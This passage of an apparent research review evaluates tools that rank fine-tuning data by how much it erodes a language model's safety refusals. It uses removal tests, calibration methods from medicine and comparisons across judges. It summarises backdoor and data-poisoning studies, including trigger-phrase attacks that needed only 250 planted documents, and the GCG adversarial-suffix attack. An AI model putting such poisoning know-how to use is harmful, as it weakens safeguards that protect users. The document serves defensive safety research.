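### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a standard test in data attribution of whether the scores of individual examples can be summed to predict the effect of a group. A tester can run it on a risk ranker as follows.

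1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, $D_1$ to $D_M$, all the same size.
2. Train a copy of the model on each subset and measure its ASR, $h_j$.
3. Predict the order of the ASRs by adding up the scores in each subset, $g_j=\sum_{z\in D_j}s(z)$.
4. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the predictions and the results:

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big((g_1,\dots,g_M),(h_1,\dots,h_M)\big).$$

Suppose a dataset consists of six equal blocks, A to F, with total scores of 9, 7, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The tester draws five random subsets of three blocks each, with these invented results.

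| Subset | Blocks | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | ASR | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E | 17 | 1 | 38% | 1 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 14 | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| 3 | A, C, F | 13 | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| 4 | B, D, F | 10 | 4 | 12% | 5 |
| 5 | C, D, E | 8 | 5 | 15% | 4 |

Four subsets are one place out, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the LDS is $1-24/120=0.8$.

The LDS uses only rankings, so it would still be 0.8 if every ASR were a tenth as large or every score a hundred times as large. A high LDS therefore shows that the sums put datasets in the right order, but not whether they predict how much harm each dataset will do.

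Five subsets are far too few for a reliable test, since a useless score would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more in 8 of the 120 possible orders. Jiao and colleagues say the test requires hundreds of training runs, which they consider infeasible for larger language models. If each subset contains half the data, training on 200 subsets takes as much compute as 100 runs on the full dataset, while a graded test with five bins takes as much as one full run.

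Hu and colleagues object that the LDS assumes effects are additive, so a method may score well because it shares that assumption. I think this is only partly right, because the ASRs come from real training runs. If examples interact strongly, an additive prediction will be wrong and its LDS will fall. The bigger problem for a risk ranker is that nearly every random half of a large dataset contains about half of S1. The LDS therefore reveals little about the model a team gets by deleting S1, or the model an attacker wants, which is trained on S1 alone.

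### Number or share as the dose

A mixing test can vary either the number of risky examples or their share of the data, and it's easy to change both by accident. If the total stays at 1,000 examples, increasing the risky ones from 100 to 500 also raises their share from 10% to 50%. Three runs are enough to separate the effect of number from the effect of share.

| Run | Risky examples | Total examples | Share |
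|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

Runs 1 and 2 will have similar ASRs if the number of risky examples matters, while runs 1 and 3 will if their share matters. Each run also needs a control of the same size in which random examples replace the risky ones.

The best evidence that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked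 with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

They found a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of planted examples, the amount of harmless data had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR).

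A backdoor is an unusually easy case, though. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted examples, so the clean data never trains the model to respond to it differently. The examples a risk ranker is meant to find weaken refusals in general, and every refusal elsewhere in the dataset counteracts them. Even in the fine-tuning experiments on backdoors, Souly and colleagues always included one refusal for every planted example, so adding unrelated data diluted the attack without changing that ratio.

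Even for a backdoor, the attack's success depends on the learning rate and the order of the data as well as the number of planted examples. The attack needed more planted examples at a lower learning rate, and it mostly failed when they all came before the harmless data. A mixing test should therefore shuffle the data and use the same learning rate in every run.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measured how harmless examples weaken refusals in general, without a trigger. They first fixed the total at 1,000 examples and raised the share of these risky examples from 10% to 100%. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 11% to 94%. Most of the rise came above a 70% share, so the ASR at 70% can't have been much over 50%. They then kept 1,000 risky examples and added up to 2,000 ordinary ones, either dialogue summaries or maths problems. The ASR stayed at 79% or higher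 in all but one mixture. Evidently, 1,000 risky examples at a lower share could do more damage than 700 at a higher share, which again suggests that the number of risky examples matters more than their share.

But those ASRs came from a keyword match, which only checks for refusal phrases. When a model graded the same kind of answers for harm from 1 to 5, the average was 2.47 before dilution and between 1.53 and 2.43 after it. The extra data apparently made the answers less harmful without bringing back the refusals. The summaries and maths problems were also unrelated to safety, like most of the harmless data in the backdoor experiments.

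I think the number of risky examples measures dose better than their share does when the rest of the data has nothing to do with refusals. When the rest includes refusals, the balance between risky examples and refusals probably matters too. Testers should report both the number and the share of risky examples, along with how much safety data the rest contains.

A ranker can be tested in mixtures by combining each bin with the same background data and training one model per mixture, much as NVIDIA did with its quality buckets for *Nemotron-CC*. Each bin should make up about the same share of its mixture as it would in the planned use. If most of the damage appears only above a 70% share, mixtures with 10% from a single bin could give a flat curve across bins even for a good ranker, while the same bins tested alone would give very different results.

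### LARF's effects in isolation and in removal

LARF has been tested both in isolation and by removal, with very different results. In isolation, its top 1,000 examples produced ASRs on DirectHarm4 that averaged 26 points higher than random examples did.

For the removal test, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets: Magicoder (programming), PubMedQA (medical questions) and MetaMath (maths). From each set, they deleted the 2,000 that LARF ranked riskiest and trained on the other 8,000. The table compares the resulting ASR on DirectHarm4 with the average from three runs in which they deleted 2,000 random examples instead.

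| Dataset | Model | Random removal | LARF removal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder | Llama 3 | 28.00% | 22.00% | −6.00 |
| Magicoder | Llama 3.1 | 14.50% | 10.25% | −4.25 |
| Magicoder | Qwen2.5 | 37.50% | 31.50% | −6.00 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3 | 29.25% | 28.75% | −0.50 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.1 | 11.00% | 10.25% | −0.75 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen2.5 | 25.75% | 20.50% | −5.25 |
| MetaMath | Llama 3 | 18.75% | 18.00% | −0.75 |
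| MetaMath | Llama 3.1 | 14.50% | 14.50% | 0.00 |
| MetaMath | Qwen2.5 | 26.25% | 25.50% | −0.75 |

The average gain is 2.7 points, about a tenth of the difference in isolation. Li and colleagues write that LARF lowered the ASR for every model and dataset, but the ASR did not change for Llama 3.1 on MetaMath. Four of the other gains are under one point. The published percentages suggest that the test has 400 requests, in which case each of those four gains is three answers or fewer. LARF never did worse than random removal, but removing Bi-Anchor's top 2,000 from PubMedQA left Llama 3.1 with an ASR of 20.5%, nearly twice the 11.0% from random removal.

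The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The isolation test used Alpaca and Dolly, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The removal test used other datasets and a stricter judge, GPT-4o, which counted only the most harmful grade. Specialised data may also contain fewer damaging examples.

Even so, a removal test on the same data and with the same judge would probably show a smaller effect too. In an isolation test, every training step uses a risky example. In a removal test, the remaining 8,000 examples may include many that do the same damage, like group B after a team deletes group A. Random removal also deletes about a fifth of the risky examples, which slightly reduces the difference between it and targeted removal. A ranker's isolation results are a poor guide to how much safer a model will be after a team deletes the top of the ranking.

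### SafeTulu and its reversal at 40%

Reddy and colleagues published a removal test in October 2026. Their SafeTulu dataset is Tulu 3 without the 20% of examples whose gradients best match those of unsafe answers. To check their choice of 20%, they also deleted other shares, trained Llama 3.2 1B on the rest with three seeds, and attacked each model with GCG. This attack adds a string of text to each harmful request and keeps altering it to make the model more likely to comply. For comparison, they repeated the test with a ranking by a language model that graded each example's content for safety. The table gives the ASR and its standard error across seeds.

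| Share deleted | Gradient ranking | Content ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 ± 1.5% | 38.0 ± 1.5% |
| 5% | 35.0 ± 1.5% | 36.3 ± 1.9% |
| 10% | 33.7 ± 1.2% | 35.0 ± 1.5% |
| 20% | 30.3 ± 0.3% | 39.0 ± 1.6% |
| 40% | 39.0 ± 0.6% | 43.0 ± 2.5% |

Deleting the riskiest fifth of the data by gradient ranking lowered the ASR by 7.7 points, but deleting the next fifth as well raised it by 8.7. Deleting by content ranking stopped helping after 10%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the gradient ranking finds about twice as much damaging data, and that beyond these points both filters start to delete data that supports safety.

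Chance may be part of the explanation. The standard errors cover only the variation between seeds, and the test has just 100 harmful requests. If the two models had been tested on different requests, the choice of requests alone would give the 8.7-point rise a standard error of 6.7 points. They were tested on the same requests, so the standard error is probably smaller. But both rankings turn upwards, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

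Losing protective data is a plausible cause. Tulu 3 includes two safety subsets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which contain many refusals. At the 20% cut-off, the gradient ranking had already deleted 39% of one and 41% of the other, about twice its average rate. One deleted example was a refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Jiao and colleagues found the same weakness in other rankings that, like this one, compare examples only with unsafe answers.

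But the loss of safety data can't explain all of the results. At 20%, the content ranking had deleted similar shares of the two subsets (33% and 44%), yet its ASR was 8.7 points higher than the gradient ranking's. The gradient ranking must have either offset the lost refusals by deleting something more damaging or deleted refusals that mattered less. Repeating the 40% run with both safety subsets left intact would show how much of the reversal comes from deleting them.

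Even a perfect ranking can produce a reversal. It would run from the most damaging examples to the most protective, so the ASR would fall as a team deleted the damaging ones and rise once it reached the protective ones. This curve has a different meaning from the U-shaped dose-response curves in medical research, because its horizontal axis is the amount of data deleted.

The size of the rise is harder to reconcile with a perfect ranking. If effects add up, the first fifth raises the ASR by 7.7 points and the second lowers it by 8.7. If the ranking is also monotone, each of the last three fifths must lower it by at least 8.7, so training on all of Tulu 3 would lower the ASR by at least 27 points, from 65% or more to 38%. Attacking Llama 3.2 1B before it trains on Tulu 3 would test this. If its ASR is below 65%, either the ranking isn't monotone, the effects don't add up, or noise has exaggerated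 the rise.

Another possible cause is the smaller amount of data. Deleting 40% leaves about 564,000 examples. The paper lists one training length, 2,297 steps. If every run had that length, the model trained on the smallest dataset saw each example about a third more often than the one trained on SafeTulu. If the runs got shorter as the data shrank, the model had fewer steps to learn refusals from the remaining examples. Either change could affect the ASR, regardless of how well the ranking identified unsafe examples.

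Deleting random examples would measure this effect, but Reddy and colleagues report random removal only at 20%.

| Model | Nothing deleted | Random 20% deleted | Top 20% by gradient deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Random removal raised the ASR on two models and lowered it on the largest, where it accounts for two of the 4.7 points the filter seems to gain. On Llama 3.2 1B, the gradient ranking beat random removal by 9.7 points when each removed 20% of the data. If removing a random 40% led to an ASR of 45%, the gradient ranking would be 6 points better than random removal, and most of the rise in ASR would come from losing data. If it led to 36%, the ranking would be worse than random removal. The published results don't show which is true.

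Whatever caused the reversal, Reddy and colleagues ran the sweep only on Llama 3.2 1B, so the best share to delete could differ for the other models.

### Delete one bin at a time

A sweep from the top always deletes S2 together with S1, so it can't show what S2 does on its own. Leaving out one bin at a time tests the whole ranking better. The tester trains five models, each on four of the five bins, and compares them with models trained after deleting a random fifth of the data. If the ranking is good, leaving out S1 lowers the ASR the most, and the benefit shrinks from S2 to S5 and may turn into harm. All the training sets are the same size, so neither the amount of data nor the number of steps can explain a difference.

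For SafeTulu, this test would also narrow down the cause of the reversal. If removing S2 alone raises the ASR well above the random control, S2 contains protective data, either because the ranking placed it too high or because the ranking naturally passes from harmful to protective data at that point. If removing S2 alone makes little difference, the reversal at 40% must come from removing S1 and S2 together, either because they interact or because too little data is left.

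The five runs take four times as much compute as a graded test in isolation, because each uses 80% of the data instead of 20%. The differences will usually be smaller too, so the test may need more seeds. In the SafeTulu sweep, a standard error of 1.5 points from three runs implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points between seeds. With that much noise, a tester would need about five runs per bin for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, not counting the noise from the choice of requests.

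## Check whether the scores predict the size of the harm

Leaving out one bin at a time measures how much each bin changes ASR. If a tool could predict those changes, a team could weigh a bin's harm against its usefulness before training on it. The predictions would need to be the right size as well as in the right order. Medical researchers have good ways of checking size, because doctors often act on a patient's predicted risk rather than on how the patient ranks against others.

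### Good ranking, wrong risks

Suppose 400 patients fall into four equal groups, each with a different risk of a heart attack. Model A predicts every group's risk correctly, and model B predicts twice the true risk for each group.

| Group of 100 | Heart attacks | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 40 | 40% | 80% |

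The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher predicted risk to a random patient who has a heart attack than to a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Both models have an AUC of 0.74, because doubling every prediction leaves the order unchanged. But if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they treat 200 patients with model A and 300 with model B.

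*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of heart disease risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million patients. Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the 20% risk threshold, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110.

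Researchers often don't check for this problem. Of the 71 studies in *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, 70 gave an AUC, but 30 gave no information about calibration.

### Average, slope and curve

The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who have the event. Model B fails this check because its average prediction is 37.5%, while the actual rate is 18.75%.

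A model can pass that check and still exaggerate the differences between patients, or understate them. The calibration slope measures this. If $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and $p$ the actual one, the tester fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}.$$

The slope $b$ should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. If it is above 1, they are too moderate. To measure the average error on the same scale, the tester fixes $b$ at 1 and estimates the calibration intercept $a$, which should be 0.

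Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. On 4,888 new patients in Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63. The intercept means that the actual odds of disease were about a third of the predicted odds, and the slope means that the predictions were too extreme. A low slope on new patients is typical of overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its development data.

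The intercept and slope can both look good even when predictions are off in the middle of the range, so the third check is a calibration curve, a smooth plot of observed risk against predicted risk. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. One suggestion is to draw the curve only with data from at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who didn't. With less data, it is reasonable to use only the intercept and slope.

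### Net benefit

None of these checks shows whether an error would change anyone's treatment. Net benefit does, by counting good and bad decisions at a chosen threshold. If doctors treat at a predicted risk of $t$ or more, and treat $TP$ patients who would have had a heart attack and $FP$ who wouldn't, out of $N$ patients in all, then

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

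The last factor comes from the threshold. Doctors who treat patients with a predicted risk of at least 20% accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so an unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much. Model A leads them to treat 60 patients who need it and 140 who don't, for a net benefit of (60 − 35)/400, or 0.063. Model B leads them to treat 70 who need it and 230 who don't, for a net benefit of 0.031. The models have the same AUC, but model A has twice the net benefit at this threshold.

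A model also has to do better than policies that need no model. *Explainable machine learning for neoplasms diagnosis via electrocardiograms*, for example, compares its cancer model with referring every patient and referring none. In the heart attack example, treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.016 and treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and even model B does better than both.

### Say exactly what the score predicts

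A heart attack within ten years is a well-defined event. "The harm of this example" isn't, because it depends on how much data the team adds, what else is in the dataset and how the team trains. Since effects don't add up, the harm of 1,000 examples isn't 1,000 times the harm of one. A sensible target is the expected change in ASR from adding a group of examples $G$ to other data $D$:

$$\Delta(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ASR}(D\cup G)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ASR}(D)\big],$$

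where each expectation is an average over seeds and the training recipe stays fixed. If $D$ is empty, the second term is the model's ASR before fine-tuning, and the target is the harm of $G$ in isolation. If $D$ is the rest of the dataset, the target is the harm that deleting $G$ would prevent.

A complete prediction might be that if a company adds these 1,000 examples to its 10,000 support transcripts and trains Qwen3-8B on the combined data, the model's attack success rate will rise by 6 points. The prediction would also specify the training setup (LoRA, three passes and a stated learning rate), the list of test requests and the judge. Anyone can check such a prediction, unlike a Bi-Anchor score of 0.88.

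### GradShield's leave-one-out score

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start from a definition of this kind. Their score for an example $z$ is the safety a model would gain if its developer left $z$ out of the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{FIHS}^*(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Safety}(\theta_{D\setminus z})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Safety}(\theta_D)\big].$$

Here $\theta_D$ stands for the parameters after fine-tuning on $D$, and FIHS stands for Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score. Measuring it directly would mean retraining for every example, so they approximate. They prove that, for a small learning rate, the score is close to an inner product of two gradients averaged over the whole course of training, with an error term that grows with the number of steps. They then make three further shortcuts:

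- They calculate the gradients only at the starting parameters $\theta_0$.
- They use one harmful request in place of a whole list.
- They replace the safety measure, which has no gradient, with $S$, the model's raw score for beginning its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") minus its raw score for beginning with "Sure".

The practical score is

$$\mathrm{FIHS}(z)=\langle u(z),\nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)\rangle,$$

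where $u(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ after any rescaling by the optimiser. It resembles Bi-Anchor, with two first words in place of two sets of reference answers.

Hu and colleagues checked some of these steps. Scores from a single request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine other requests, and during harmful fine-tuning $S$ began to drop at about the time ASR began to rise. But they report no runs that leave out a single example, so we don't know how closely the practical score matches the effect it stands for.

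Such runs might not have helped. In the main experiment, mixing 100 openly harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 4% to 98%. Leaving out one of the 100 would presumably change almost nothing, because the other 99 do the same damage. Every harmful example would therefore score close to zero under the exact definition, even though deleting all of them would make the model safe again. Hu and colleagues recognise that their definition fails once harmful data has saturated the model, which is one reason they calculate the score at the start. Groups of at least 50 or 100 examples are a better unit for a calibration test.

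GradShield chooses its cut-off from the shape of the score distribution. It fits one bell curve to the scores and then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield deletes everything above the top of the lower group. Otherwise it deletes scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, which in a perfect bell curve is about 2.3% of the data, however harmful those examples are. The cut-off therefore doesn't predict the attack success rate (ASR), and GradShield has to train a model to find it. It first fine-tunes on all the data and filters only if the model fails a safety test. It then retrains, tests safety and usefulness again, and moves the cut-off if either result is too low.

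It works well as a filter. In the main experiment it cut the ASR from 98% to 1%, compared with 7% for Llama Guard. With 100 examples that only teach the model a new, obedient identity, it cut the ASR from 75% to 1%, while Llama Guard left it at 53%. These results come from keyword matching on 100 requests. The abstract's claim that the ASR is consistently below 6% is slightly too strong, because one result in the main table is exactly 6%. When 90% of the data was harmful, the ASR was still 95% after one round of filtering and 25% after two. At 50% harmful data, it was 26% after the first cut-off and 1% after the second. The first cut-off works less well as the share of harmful data rises, and this can be seen only by retraining the model.

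### Predictions made before training

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict a trained model's behaviour without training it. Its method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), averages the hidden states of the training examples, adds a multiple of that average to the untrained model's hidden states while it answers test questions, and counts how often the behaviour appears. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. In the first four rows, the training data looked innocent but carried a hidden preference, and the figures are the percentage of answers that named the favoured thing. In the last four rows, the figures are the percentage of unsafe answers.

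| Training data | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Instructions, some on safety | 40.75 | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions, none on safety | 40.75 | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 40.75 | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 40.75 | 44.85 | 45.40 |

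The predicted direction is right in seven of the eight rows. The predicted size is close for pandas and the UK but far off for Reagan. The last four rows are the reverse of the Framingham case. Their average prediction is only 2.3 points too high, but the two datasets with the highest predictions were the two least harmful, and Spearman's correlation is −0.6.

MDF's success at predicting direction may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The results depend heavily on the multiple, and Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the "best result". They print results for whole-number multiples from −4 to 4 for the two instruction datasets, and the multiple they kept for each gives the highest rate among those of 0 or more. If they chose the multiple this way for every dataset, MDF could hardly ever predict a fall, because a multiple of 0 leaves the model unchanged. A fair test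 would choose the multiple using some datasets and then predict the results for others.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that kind, though it predicts only whether a fault such as sycophancy or deception will clearly increase, not by how much. The paper fits a logistic regression to four signals: how often the fault increased in earlier training runs, two ratings based on an AI's reading of the dataset, and how often the model showed the fault before training. On 426 cases with new datasets and stronger models, the regression had an AUC of 0.801. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals and asked for a probability, had an AUC of 0.785.

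GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were much worse, however. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the fault increased and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. It was 0.134 for the regression and 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault increased in 95 of the 426 cases, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored 0.173. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were worse than that constant forecast because they hadn't been fitted to past outcomes.

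The size of a change may also depend on different factors from its direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studies how pushing a model's internal activity towards one behaviour affects its other behaviours. How much another behaviour changed depended mostly on that behaviour, but whether it rose or fell depended on both that behaviour and the one being steered towards. Steering isn't training, but a score that detects which way an example pushes a model could similarly fail to predict how far the model will move.

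### A perfect order with the wrong sizes

Suppose someone had predicted ASRs of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0% for the five bins that SQSD (Beaver) made from Dolly. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on those bins, the ASRs were 71.27, 29.45, 10.18, 7.27 and 2.55%. The predictions put the bins in the right order, but their average of 20% is about 4 points below the actual average of 24.1%.

A prediction of 0% has no log-odds, so the slope here uses plain percentages. The predictions differ from their average by 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 points, and the slope is

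$$b=\frac{20(71.27)+10(29.45)-10(7.27)-20(2.55)}{20^2+10^2+10^2+20^2}=\frac{1596}{1000}\approx1.6.$$

The predictions are too moderate, but the slope alone doesn't show how the error varies. The prediction for S2 is almost exactly right, while S1 is 31 points worse than predicted and S3 is only half as bad as predicted.

With one run per bin and a standard deviation of 7 points between seeds, the standard error is 0.22 for the slope and 3.1 points for the average, so the slope is clearly above 1, but the 4-point gap could easily be chance.

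How much these errors matter depends on the decision. Suppose five customers each upload one of the five bins to a fine-tuning service, and the service thinks the benefit of hosting a customer's model offsets a fixed number of ASR points. Rejecting an upload then gains the resulting model's true ASR minus that number. This is net benefit measured in ASR points instead of patients. Because each upload trains a separate model, the calculation doesn't assume that the effects of different bins add up within one model.

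| Value of hosting | Rejected on the predictions | Gain | Gain with correct predictions | Gain from rejecting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | S1–S4 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.7 |
| 15 points | S1–S3 | 65.9 | 70.7 | 45.7 |
| 50 points | None | 0.0 | 21.3 | −129.3 |

With a cutoff of 5 points, bad calibration causes no wrong decisions. With a cutoff of 15, it makes the service turn away one harmless customer. With a cutoff of 50, the service accepts every upload, including one that produces a model with an ASR of 71%.

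### Fit a calibration map and test it on new data

A calibration map is a rule that turns raw scores into predicted ASRs. A tester can build and check one as follows.

1. Write down the target: the amount of data, what it joins, the model, the recipe, the requests and the judge.
2. Score at least two datasets, cut each into bins, and record the average raw score in each bin.
3. Train on every bin with several seeds and measure the ASRs.
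4. Fit a curve that rises with the score and stays between 0 and 100%. With few bins, use a straight line in log-odds.
5. Freeze the curve, predict the ASR for each bin of a dataset that played no part in the fit, and only then train on those bins.
6. Report the average error, the slope and the largest error, and plot observed against predicted ASRs.

The SQSD results can illustrate steps 4 to 6. For simplicity, let the score $s$ be a bin's place in the ranking, from 2 for S1 down to −2 for S5. Fitting the line to the Dolly results by least squares gives

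$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=-1.67+1.08\,s.$$

The next table tests this map on Alpaca, with the same model and ranker.

| Bin | Dolly, observed | Map fitted to Dolly | Alpaca, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 71.27% | 62.0% | 50.91% |
| S2 | 29.45% | 35.7% | 19.09% |
| S3 | 10.18% | 15.9% | 18.73% |
| S4 | 7.27% | 6.0% | 7.27% |
| S5 | 2.55% | 2.1% | 3.27% |

On Alpaca, the map's predictions are 4.5 points too high on average. Their slope is 0.72 in plain percentages, which means they are too extreme, like those of the coronary model in Innsbruck. The average error, ignoring its sign, is 6.6 points. The invented predictions of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0% would have done better, with an average error of 5.8 points, a slope of 1.07 and an average almost exactly right. That is luck, but it shows that a map fitted to one dataset can be of little use on another. Calibration also depends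 on the dataset, since the same five numbers had a slope of 1.6 on Dolly.

Part of the trouble is that a bin's rank isn't comparable between datasets. Raw scores should do better, provided a given score means the same thing in both.

When a medical model predicts poorly at a new hospital, the smallest fix is to change only its intercept. Here, lowering the intercept from −1.67 to −2.02 makes the average prediction correct for Alpaca and cuts the average error to 4.6 points. A team with a new dataset could estimate that shift from a few training runs on random samples. This requires less training than running every bin, though a random mixture may do more or less harm than the average of its parts.

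A more flexible map, such as isotonic regression, can fit a curve that the straight line misses, but it needs more bins and doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a model ranked patients extremely well, but its highest predictions were still too extreme after isotonic recalibration.

### Is it worth the training runs?

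Fitting a map to two datasets and testing it on a third, with five bins and three seeds each, takes 45 training runs. Chen and colleagues fitted their regression to the results of 154 fine-tuning runs, although each run provided data on about 15 faults, and performance levelled off with less than half of the data. A team with one dataset and one model is better off training on the data and measuring the ASR, as GradShield does before filtering. Calibration is worthwhile for a service that puts thousands of uploads through the same recipe, or where a full training run costs far more than a run on 1,000 examples.

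The other main objection is that removing data requires only a ranking of the examples. This is true for a team that will delete a fixed share of its data, so such a team can skip this test. Framingham's overestimates matter only because the number of men treated depends on the predictions.

Dependence on the training recipe is a harder problem. Wang and colleagues used SQSD scores from LoRA training to rank data for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, which changes all the weights, at a learning rate a tenth as high. The order held, with ASRs of 10.73, 7.82, 5.27, 3.82 and 2.55%, but the sizes changed. In SQSD's four LoRA tests on that model, S1 had led to ASRs between 41% and 71%, so a map fitted to any of them would have predicted an ASR for S1 at least three times the real one.

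Heart surgeons have a similar problem, because patients and operations change. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that the developers of one established set of surgical risk models re-estimate them periodically. A service would have to do the same whenever it changed its base model, learning rate or judge. Each time, it would need a few new training runs to measure how inaccurate the old mapping from scores to harm had become.

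## Check that the ranking holds for other models, settings and harm measures

A new base model, learning rate or judge can change the order of the bins as well as the size of the harm. A finding that a ranking is monotone therefore applies only to the combination of ranker, model, dataset, training recipe and harm measure that was tested. The harm measure is the easiest of these to vary because changing it doesn't require retraining the models.

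### The same models, other requests

Wang and colleagues tested each of their 210 fine-tuned models on three lists of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) for SQSD (Beaver) with Qwen3-8B and Alpaca.

| List of requests | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CategoricalHarmfulQA | 50.91 | 19.09 | 18.73 | 7.27 | 3.27 |
| HEx-PHI | 61.38 | 28.97 | 27.59 | 18.28 | 11.03 |
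| AdvBench | 70.00 | 17.69 | 75.96 | 8.65 | 2.88 |

The curve is monotone on the first two lists. On AdvBench, S3 did more harm than any other bin, and more than four times as much as S2.

That figure may be a misprint. In the other 209 models, the AdvBench ASR is never more than 21 points above the HEx-PHI ASR, but here the gap is 48 points. The published rates fit a list of 520 requests, and 83 of 520 is 15.96%, which differs from the printed figure by one digit. That value would also make the row monotone. But the table marks the row as a failure, which agrees with the printed figure, so only the original answers could settle the question.

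In eight of the 12 SQSD settings, the curve is monotone on all three lists. For the other four, the next table gives the largest rise on each list in percentage points.

| SQSD version, model, dataset | CategoricalHarmfulQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Llama 3.1, Dolly | 14.9 | 13.8 | 25.9 |
| Aegis, Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Beaver, Qwen3, Alpaca | 0 | 58.3 | 0 |
| Beaver, Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

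The published table gives the second of these rows a tick on HEx-PHI, although the ASR rises from 23.10% in S3 to 26.90% in S4, so it is safer to check the numbers than to rely on the ticks.

A ranker that fails on one list of harmful prompts can also pass on another. LARF was never monotone on CategoricalHarmfulQA, but with Qwen3-8B it was monotone on AdvBench for both datasets. On Dolly, its AdvBench ASRs from S1 to S5 were 50.19, 22.88, 5.96, 0.77 and 0.19%. The S4 model, which had looked worse than the S3 model on CategoricalHarmfulQA, was safer on both other lists. For Self-Inf-N, with the same model and dataset, ASR fell from 48% for S1 to 21% for S5 on CategoricalHarmfulQA but rose from 4% to 9% on AdvBench.

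One plausible reason is that the lists cover different harms, and a bin may weaken refusals for only some of them. SORRY-Bench, the list that Fraser and colleagues used, covers 44 categories, from terrorism to unqualified medical and legal advice. A ranker could do well on such a list by finding data that makes a model give legal advice. Testers can check for this by reporting each bin's ASR by category, which requires no further training.

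### Who decides what is harmful

Rescoring the same answers with a different judge takes even less work. On CategoricalHarmfulQA, Gradient Bi-Anchor has only one monotone curve when harm is measured by ASR, with Llama 3.1 and Dolly. That curve is no longer monotone under Wang and colleagues' Safety Score, because the answers from S2 got a worse average score (−3.04) than those from S1 (−2.39). Neither result is wrong, since ASR counts harmful answers, while an average score also reflects how bad each one is.

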